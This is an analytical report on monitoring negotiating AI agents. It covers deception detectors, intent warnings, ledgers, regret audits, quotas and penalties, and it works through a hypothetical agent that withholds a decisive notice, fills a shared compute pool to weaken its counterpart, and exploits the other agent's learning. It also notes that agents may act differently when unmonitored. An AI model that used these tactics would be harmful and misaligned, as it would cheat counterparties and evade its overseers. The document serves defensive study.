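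Taking the highest of the four scores instead of their average would raise the index to 0.5. Cai and colleagues tried this, and it did worse than averaging with all 15 models they used to run DECOR, because the deceptive answers in their test tended to manipulate information moderately in several ways at once. A negotiator that hides one decisive document but is otherwise candid does not fit that pattern, so a constraint layer might do better with a separate alarm for any severe score on a decisive fact.

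The test used 600 answers that the model DeepSeek-R1 gave in scenarios such as sales and healthcare, each labelled by two human experts. DECOR's AUROC was 0.935 when it ran on GPT-4o and up to 0.974 on newer models. Asking GPT-4o directly whether an answer was deceptive gave 0.899, and a rival method scored 0.931. Splitting the context into facts was essential to the improvement. When Cai and colleagues applied the four scores to the whole context at once, the AUROC fell to 0.891, slightly below the result of asking GPT-4o directly.

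These scenarios were probably easier than a negotiation. Many stated the deceptive aim, such as a marketing manager wanting to create the illusion of a steep discount, and DECOR treated that aim as one of the decisive facts. A's instructions would only be to get a good price. Negotiations also take several turns, so the lower scores on 47 longer conversations are more relevant. DECOR's AUROC on these was 0.654, the next best method's was 0.597, and both varied by about 0.06 between runs. The simple question scored 0.399, worse than guessing.

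DECOR failed to flag a sales assistant that admitted one product was less suitable for sensitive skin but steered the customer towards it anyway. It also wrongly flagged an honest statement about a celebrity's break because it interpreted "focus on personal well-being" as implying an illness. Negotiation would add another source of false alarms, because A leaves its own price limit, a decisive fact, out of every message. A designer would therefore have to remove the facts that A may keep private before DECOR scored the rest.

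### Naming the sender's intent

B's own layer can't use DECOR in this way because it doesn't have A's notices, but it can still assess what a message seems designed to achieve. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this Deceptive Intent Shielding. A second model, the analyst, reads a piece of evidence and writes a short description of its likely intent, such as selective citation. The system places this description before the evidence as a warning, and the main model then reads both.

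Wan and colleagues created 4,800 false claims with fabricated supporting evidence. One model role drafted the evidence, another looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrote the evidence to remove those conflicts. The evidence raised models' belief in the false claims by 93 percent on average. Extended reasoning did not protect models. One model's belief scores were 23 percent higher with reasoning on than off, perhaps because it worked out what the fabricated evidence implied without questioning the evidence itself.

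The warnings partly reversed the effect of the fabricated evidence. For the subtlest false claims, GPT-5's average belief on a five-point scale was 1.94 without the evidence and 3.91 with it. A warning from GPT-4.1 lowered it to 2.81, and one from the open model Qwen2.5-72B lowered it to 3.51. Across all the models tested, GPT-4.1's warnings reduced belief by 31.8 percent and Qwen's by 11.0 percent. GPT-4.1 had also written the fabricated evidence, which may have made it unusually good at recognising that evidence. A layer facing an unknown opponent would probably perform closer to Qwen's level.

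Every claim in the test was false, so we cannot tell from these results how much the warnings would reduce belief in honest evidence. Wan and colleagues argue that intent is easy to recognise because GPT-5 identified about 99 percent of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim, but honest evidence supports its claim too. In a negotiation, an analyst could correctly write under nearly every message that the sender wants B to accept less. A useful warning has to be more specific, such as "These notices describe when the pool will close but not whether jobs will still run." B could then ask the operator whether jobs will still run, even though neither B nor the analyst has seen the fourth notice.

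### When withholding counts as deception

Evaluating any of these detectors requires labelled examples, and omissions are the hardest to label. In their study of confidence, Asad and colleagues had GPT-5-Nano label responses under detailed written rules. The model had to identify who would be misled, what important false belief the response would create or preserve, and what evidence showed that this was deliberate. Withholding information counts as deceptive only if the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a false impression. The rules also list ten innocent explanations, including ordinary error, leaving out irrelevant details, openly declining to answer, and considering a deception but rejecting it.

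Applied to A, the rules would give roughly these labels:

| What A does | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to reveal its price limit | Not deceptive | It withholds the figure openly |
| Sends a summary saying that every job will run as usual | Not deceptive | The missing details would not change B's conclusion |
| Considers hiding the fourth notice, then sends all four | Not deceptive | It rejected the plan |
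| Forwards three notices, with nothing to show why | Not deceptive, for lack of evidence | It may have overlooked the fourth |
| Forwards three notices after writing that the fourth would weaken its position | Deceptive | It misleads B about the pool, and its reasoning shows why |

The last two rows describe the same message. When the evidence is ambiguous, the labeller must record "no deception", which protects agents that make honest mistakes. But an agent that writes down less of its reasoning will also be labelled deceptive less often. A detector trained on these labels may therefore miss omissions when the motive is not recorded. This is a reason to keep the all-or-nothing rule for the operator's notices, since proving a breach requires no evidence of motive.

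When the labeller could read the reasoning, the labels were fairly reliable and agreed well with those of human annotators, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.92 out of 1 for deceptive responses. People also disagree about such cases sometimes. The experts who labelled answers for DECOR agreed least about education, where evasive wording was hard to distinguish from simplification for students.

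### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose agents in a marketplace send 1,000 messages, of which 50 are misleading. A detector catches 90 percent of the misleading ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Honest | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32 percent) are right. The detector flags 90 percent of misleading messages and 10 percent of honest ones, but honest messages are so much more common that false alarms outnumber correct ones. In DECOR's test set, 47 percent of the answers were deceptive. At that rate, 89 percent of the same detector's alarms would be right, so good results on a balanced test are a poor guide to how many alarms will be right in use.

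Nobody knows how often negotiating agents send misleading messages, and the rate may be much higher than 5 percent. In the contract bidding that Ying and colleagues studied, most sessions contained at least one false claim. A marketplace should therefore check a random sample of messages by hand, including ones its detector didn't flag, before deciding how far to trust the detector.

False alarms also accumulate over a negotiation. If an honest agent sends six messages and each has an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 47 percent chance of at least one. A layer that flags a conversation whenever it flags any one message would therefore flag nearly half of such honest agents.

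A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it examines only the 140 flagged messages, with the same error rates as the first detector but independent errors. It would confirm about 40 of the 45 correct alarms and 10 of the 95 false ones, so about four in five of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two language models reading the same message may well misunderstand it in the same way. A check of the operator's log is more likely to be independent.

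False alarms hurt honest agents even when the response is mild. Suppose all 1,000 messages are claims of a fallback of 40, and each alarm makes B ignore the claim and hold out for an even split. B recovers 10 from each of the 45 flagged liars, or 450 in total. The 95 flagged honest agents, who really could make 40 alone, each get 50 instead of 60, so together they lose 950.

### Whether a warning changes the outcome

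A correct alarm is useful only if B negotiates differently because of it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026) tested something similar. Five agents negotiated over a series of 20 projects, and one secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. A deal needed four votes, and every game contained a deal good enough for all four honest agents, so they could always pass one without the saboteur.

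After each game, the agents scored how much they trusted one another, and they carried only these scores into the next game. By the fifth game in the main setting, they gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5 percent of assessments. Yet receiving the scores did not significantly increase how often games ended in a deal for either of the two models studied most closely. Sarker and colleagues then added instructions on what the scores meant and how to use them when proposing and voting. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal when agents chose their own criteria for trust. The two settings differ in how many of the honest agents bargained hard.

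| Model and setting | No scores | Scores only | Scores and instructions | Random scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 45.0 | 68.5 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 48.5 | 52.5 | 33.5 |

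For Grok, the scores and instructions together raised agreement by up to 23 points. Random scores with the same instructions produced no significant gain, so the agents needed accurate information. Sarker and colleagues also reused the trust scores from the earlier Grok runs without instructions and added only the instructions. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on how the agents had formed the scores, so the agents had already known enough to do better but had not acted on it.

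Their written reasoning suggests why. One agent wrote that it trusted the proposer but rejected the deal because the others might still concede more. Another correctly distrusted the saboteur and expected it to vote no, so it concluded that the deal would fail, even though the honest agents could have passed it without the saboteur.

Gemini benefited less, even though it identified the saboteur more reliably than Grok when using this method. Instructions that help one model may therefore do little for another, so a marketplace would need to test its warnings on the models its customers use.

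The study concerns sabotage rather than misleading messages, and it measures whether agents reach a deal, not how they divide it. An agent like B usually reaches a deal anyway and needs a better share. Still, the results suggest that a warning such as "A may be misleading you" is too vague. B can act on a more specific instruction to estimate A's fallback only from documents and to ask the operator whether jobs will run during the shutdowns. B also loses little by following this instruction when the alarm is false, provided that an honest A can supply the documents.

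## Detecting depletion and exploited learning, and choosing a response

A can fill the shared pool or teach B to accept low offers while sending only honest messages. A detector that reads only messages will miss this, so a constraint layer has to examine records of the agents' actions.

### A ledger for the pool

The pool's operator can keep a dated ledger of who booked how much computing time, who released it and whose requests failed. The ledger should also record whether anyone collected the results, because throwaway jobs keep the machines as busy as real ones do and can't be detected from hours in use alone.

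Suppose the pool has 100 hours a week, first come, first served, and the talks begin at the end of week 4.

| Week | Hours A booked | Hours whose results A's firm collected | Hours B requested | Hours B received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 44 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 47 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 39 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 12 | 50 | 0 |

To measure B's loss in week 4, the layer can compare B's options with those it would have had under a reference policy, as Yang and colleagues do for their bystander. A's past average of 45 booked hours a week can serve as the reference. Suppose B has four possible jobs, which need 20, 30, 40 and 50 hours. B could have run any one of them if A had booked 45 hours, but it can run none with the pool full. Counting jobs is cruder than calculating empowerment, but both firms can check the count.

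A can manipulate this reference by filling the pool every week for two months before the talks, so that week 4 looks normal. A comparison with similar customers would be harder to manipulate. B's failed requests can also be misleading, because B may adapt to the shortage. Yang and colleagues keep the bystander's way of responding fixed so that any difference comes from the assistant, but they note that real people may adapt. If B has found the pool full for two months, it may stop asking, and its failed requests will fall to zero even though it still needs the time. The layer should therefore use B's requests from before the shortage.

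When several organisations are involved, they also need a way to trust the ledger. Reid and colleagues recommend identities that link each agent to a responsible firm, a shared log that reveals any tampering, and a cryptographic signature from each firm on the entries for its own agents. Signing commits a firm to an entry but does not prove that the entry is true.

### Evidence of motive

The ledger shows that B lost its options in week 4, but not why. One large booking could result from a busy week, fear of a shortage, hoarding or an attempt to weaken B. Three patterns would suggest an attempt to weaken B, though each also has innocent causes.

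| Pattern | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A takes more than it uses | The extra hours help A only by keeping others out | Jobs failed, or A booked a safety margin |
| A books just before the talks and releases the hours after signing | A wanted the hours only while it was bargaining | A was preparing to start the joint order early |
| A runs jobs that cost more than they earn | Something other than the jobs must repay the cost | A bad forecast, or a contract with a minimum purchase |

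A hypothetical example shows how the patterns combine. Suppose one in 20 firms that fill the pool does so to weaken a partner. Suspicious timing appears in 90 percent of those cases versus 15 percent of innocent ones, overbooking in 80 versus 20 percent, and losses in 60 versus 5 percent. Timing alone then raises the probability of a deliberate attempt from 5 to 24 percent. Timing and overbooking together raise it to 56 percent, and all three patterns to 94 percent.

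This assumes that the patterns occur independently, which is doubtful. A firm that expects to win a joint order will book capacity for it just before the talks and leave the hours unused if the talks fail, so one honest mistake produces both suspicious patterns.

A's record over many negotiations would be more informative, especially if A fills the pool only before talks with firms that depend on the pool. A marketplace could get an answer sooner by running A in a simulation. Reid and colleagues recommend shared test environments, because no firm can test the combined system alone. They also recommend checking whether agents behave differently when told nobody is monitoring them. This matters here because an agent that recognises a test may not fill the pool.

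### Auditing regret from transcripts

For exploited learning, the closest existing tool comes from competition policy. Pricing algorithms can settle on high prices without the sellers agreeing to it, which regulators have trouble proving. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs only a seller's data, not its source code. They treat a seller as competitive if it responds about as well as it can to the market, and they use swap regret to measure how far it falls short. A seller that keeps charging a high price when a lower one would have earned it more has high regret and fails the audit.

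The audit works as follows:

1. In every round, the algorithm records the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability with which it chose each price.
2. The auditor estimates what other prices would have earned. If the algorithm charges a low price at random in one round out of ten, each of those rounds counts ten times.
3. For each price the seller used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have added most to its profit. The average gain per round is the seller's regret.
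4. The auditor does not know the seller's costs, so it repeats the calculation for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest result.
5. With high probability, a seller whose true regret is below a set threshold passes, and one whose lowest plausible regret is above twice the threshold fails.

Suppose that in each of 40 rounds, A first offers B 0.4 of the joint gain. A also files a sealed second offer of 0.5, which B will receive if it refuses the first. B accepts the first offer every time and earns 40 × 0.4 = 16. If B had held out every time instead, it would have earned 40 × 0.5 = 20, so its swap regret is 4, or 0.1 per round.

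The sealed offers make this easy, because they record what a refusal would have earned. When such outcomes are on record, as Hartline explains, the calculation requires no statistical estimate. Without them, the auditor would have nothing to work from, since B never held out. B would have to refuse at random now and then, and the audit would need a lot of data. Hartline's formula for the number of rounds, up to a constant factor, is:

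(number of actions × highest payoff ÷ (lowest probability of trying an action × regret threshold))² × log(number of actions ÷ chance of error)

The upper bound on the number of rounds needed is about 590,000, given two actions, a highest payoff of 1, a 10 percent chance of refusing, a threshold of 0.05 and a 5 percent chance of error. Fewer may be enough, but 40 is far too few.

### A loss without a culprit

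A swap regret of 4 shows that B could have made more money, but not who caused the loss. The 40 rounds look the same whether A refused B's demands in earlier rounds until B stopped making them, B's developer trained it to be agreeable, or B's firm told it to close deals quickly.

Auditing A as well might expose the manipulation, because teaching an opponent usually means giving up some payoff, but A could still pass. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that a seller that manipulates another into high prices would itself fail their audit. The weekly negotiations, in which A never offers more than 40 of the 100, show how A could avoid failing.

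If B gives in after ten weeks, A has lost 300 by not offering 50 but gains 420 over the rest of the year, so an audit of the whole year finds no regret. An audit of only the first ten weeks would show a regret of 30 per week, but it could not distinguish a plan to teach B from ordinary stubbornness.

B's resistance counts as the mistake under the same audit, because B's regret grows while B holds out and stops growing when A's tactic succeeds.

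The size of the loss could be a better clue in some games. According to *No Coin Left Behind* (2026), an opponent that wants both the full value of the game and the largest regret that the learner's algorithm allows must actively exploit that algorithm's update rule. A loss close to that maximum would therefore suggest deliberate exploitation. However, an auditor would need to know which algorithm B runs. The benchmark is also the value of a zero-sum game, and negotiations that can fail and leave both sides worse off are not zero-sum.

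The audit also requires B's private payoffs. The figure of 4 assumes that holding out costs B's firm nothing. B's regret falls to 2 if each refusal costs the firm 0.05 in delay, and to zero if each costs 0.1. Only B's firm knows the true cost, and a firm with a complaint has reason to understate it.

Auditors of collusion face the same problem with sellers' costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang simulated sellers whose algorithms had settled on high prices. The auditor found high regret when it knew the costs to within a narrow range. When the range extended far above the true costs, the sellers passed, because their prices would have been sensible for a firm with higher costs. An auditor that allowed B's delay cost to be anything up to 0.1 would likewise find no loss.

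The burden of proof would also need to change. Where data are missing, the 2025 version assumes the highest regret that fits the record, because its designers want sellers to prove that they are competitive. They accept that an incompetent seller will fail the audit, since good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain. That is reasonable when the seller is under suspicion, but in the negotiation B has the regret and A is accused. The same assumption would hold A responsible for rounds that nobody played, so an audit that supports a complaint against A should assume the lowest regret that fits the record.

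The audit is more useful to B's own firm, which knows its payoffs and can run it as a routine check without accusing anyone.

### Six responses

Once the layer has some evidence, it can respond in several ways. The table compares them for the filled pool, assuming the layer acts before the firms sign.

| Response | Effect if A wants to weaken B | Cost if A needs the hours |
|---|---|---|
| Block the booking | B keeps its fallback of 20 | A's real work does not get done |
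| Delay the deal until the pool clears | B regains its fallback before it signs | Both firms wait, which hurts the less patient one more |
| Require A to disclose what the hours are for | B learns why the pool is full but still cannot use it | A reveals its business plans |
| Charge for hours beyond normal use | Filling the pool stops paying once the charge exceeds 10 | A pays more for real work |
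| Reserve part of the pool for B | B keeps its fallback | Some of A's work may have to wait while hours stand idle |
| Strengthen B's bargaining | Little, because skill does not restore the hours | None |

The table omits blocking the whole deal because that would hurt B most. With the pool full, A would fall back on 20 and B on nothing. Delay is safer after signing than before it. Reid and colleagues suggest clearance periods, during which a firm can still stop a deal its agent has made, and contract terms that let firms cancel valuable deals. B's firm could then check the ledger without holding up the talks, although such checks happen at human speed.

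Strengthening B looks like the best response to exploited learning. The layer can't reasonably block an offer of 40 or charge A for refusing to go higher, because an agent must be free to refuse. If B's firm finds a regret of 4 in its own records, it can tell B to hold out more often, or clear the notes in which B recorded that holding out fails. The firm could recover up to 0.1 per round without proving anything about A. The gain may not last, because A can lower its second offer once B starts refusing the first.

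A charge deters A only if A expects to pay it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition that the chance of detection times the penalty must at least equal the gain. If the ledger exposes four out of ten deliberate attempts to fill the pool, and each attempt gains A 10, the penalty must be at least 25.

Researchers tested penalties on pairs of language models acting as firms that sold the same two goods. Without rules, the firms often divided the market so that each dominated one good. Under the penalty system, software checked public market data for signs of this and moved offenders from a warning to a fine to suspension. Firms could return to good standing after a time or by earning credits. The rules were public, and a permanent log recorded every step. Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent. A written ban in the firms'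 instructions, with no penalties attached, made no reliable difference.

This is good evidence that enforcement works better than instructions alone, at least for the small 2025 models in the experiment. Milder collusion remained, with the average score falling from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. The software's checks and the final score were also both based on how the firms had divided the market, so the agents could have colluded in another way without affecting either. The reason for filling a pool is harder to detect than market division, which leaves clear traces in sales figures.

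### Quotas and reserved shares

Voluntary restraint is unlikely to work. Reid and colleagues argue that when one organisation's agents respect a shared resource, organisations whose agents do not will quickly extract more of it. If B never books more than half of the pool but A books all of it, as in week 4, B has nothing to fall back on and its share of the deal drops to 40. B's firm then has reason to drop its restraint before the next talks. Agents that see others taking too much may also take more, which speeds up the depletion. Reid and colleagues conclude that the shared framework must enforce the limits, citing classic research on commons that survived through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated offences.

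Suppose the firms agree that each may book at most 50 hours a week. A's booking of 100 hours in week 4 is then a breach, which the layer can detect without estimating A's motive or B's fallback. The agreed limit serves as the reference policy. The operator's software can refuse any booking that takes A past 50 hours. The non-interference rule now also applies, because half of the pool belongs to B and A would be seizing it. A can still fill its own half with throwaway jobs, but B keeps its fallback of 20, so A gains nothing in the talks.

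A fixed quota wastes capacity when needs differ. If A and B each get 50 hours, but A has 70 hours of useful work and B has only 20, then 30 of B's hours sit idle while 20 hours of A's work wait. A reserved share would avoid most of this waste. A could borrow B's unused hours, but B could reclaim them at short notice, so B's fallback would stay intact.

A firm could also evade a quota by registering several agents. Reid and colleagues call this kind of fraud a Sybil attack, in which one agent poses as many, and recommend identities that reveal when one party controls several agents. The quota should therefore apply to the firm rather than to each agent.

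Reid and colleagues also propose circuit breakers, which slow or pause everyone's use when total use gets too high. They want the trigger levels kept secret so that agents can't game them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead published all their rules. For A and B, a quota has to be public, because an agent can't fairly be in breach of a limit it doesn't know. The trigger level for a circuit breaker can stay secret, because a circuit breaker doesn't accuse anyone of a breach.

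### Auctions with equal budgets

The firms still have to decide how large each share should be. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests auctioning shared resources, such as computing power and priority slots, and giving every user the same amount of a special currency to bid with. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A division passes his "envy test" if no one would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

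Suppose each firm gets 60 credits a week and the operator raises the price until it has buyers for exactly 100 hours. B wants 50 hours, and A wants all 100. At 0.6 credits an hour, A could afford all 100 hours, but B's demand brings the total to 150, so the price rises. At 1.2 credits, each firm can afford 50 hours, and the price stops rising. A can't shut B out, because it would need 120 credits to buy all 100 hours at that price. Both firms end up with 50 hours and no credits, so neither envies the other.

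But A's unnecessary bids still cost B its whole budget. If A had bid for only 40 hours, there would have been enough for both at almost any price, and B could have saved its credits for another week. An auction therefore stops A from emptying the pool, but A can still make B's share expensive.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that more capable agents may bid more cleverly or get more out of the resources they win, so equal budgets do not guarantee a fair result. People without agents would need some other protection. A reserved share requires less skill from a weak agent, because B does not have to bid well to keep it.

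### Who runs the layer

When one company owns both agents, it can inspect them, change them or shut them down. Agents with different owners need some shared authority, and each candidate for that role has its own interests.

- A's firm can see A's records, but it loses 10 whenever it stops A from filling the pool.
- B's firm can see B's payoffs, but it gains from accusing A.
- The pool's operator can enforce a quota in software. But it sells computing time, so it has little reason to ask whether A's jobs are useful, and it may not know that A and B are negotiating.
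- The marketplace can see the offers and the deals, but it may have designs of its own on the traders' profits.

Checking each trader's swap regret might not reveal that a marketplace owner is manipulating sellers. Collina and colleagues proved that an owner can manipulate sellers as a group even when no individual seller has swap regret. If a marketplace audits its own customers, someone therefore needs to audit the marketplace as well.

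Dividing the work would be safer. The operator could enforce the quota, each firm could check its own agent's regret, and an outside arbitrator could use the ledger to settle disputes. Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing on the arbitrator, the standard of evidence and the cancellation period in advance. Otherwise each firm can insist that its own agent behaved correctly, and nobody has the authority to decide.

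On the open internet, nobody can require A's firm to join such an arrangement. B's firm could still protect itself by buying computing time in its own name, so its fallback does not depend on a pool that A can fill.

### Limiting false accusations

If an accusation suspends A's access to the pool, B can gain 10 by lying, so checking the accusation should not change either side's bargaining position. The firms could sign at 60/40 and start the joint order while the arbitrator holds the disputed 10 from A's share, leaving A with 50 and B with 40 until the check is finished. Neither side's fallback would change, and B would receive the extra 10 only if the ledger supported its complaint.

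The accuser could also pay a deposit, which it loses if the complaint fails. Suppose a successful complaint wins 10, the deposit is 2, and false complaints succeed 5 percent of the time while honest ones succeed 60 percent of the time. A false complaint then loses 1.4 on average (0.5 in gains minus 1.9 in lost deposits), while an honest one gains 5.2 (6 minus 0.8). The deposit should be a fraction of the disputed sum, so that small firms can afford to complain about small deals.

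Rewards for informers are riskier. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes leniency for agents that report a collusive scheme, with larger benefits for earlier reports. This makes sense for partners in a secret agreement, because each has to worry that the other will confess first. A and B are opponents, so rewarding them for reporting each other would encourage hasty accusations. Leniency could instead apply to an agent that reports its own breach. If A admits before the talks that it has exceeded its quota, and releases the hours, it could pay a smaller fine than if the operator had found the breach.
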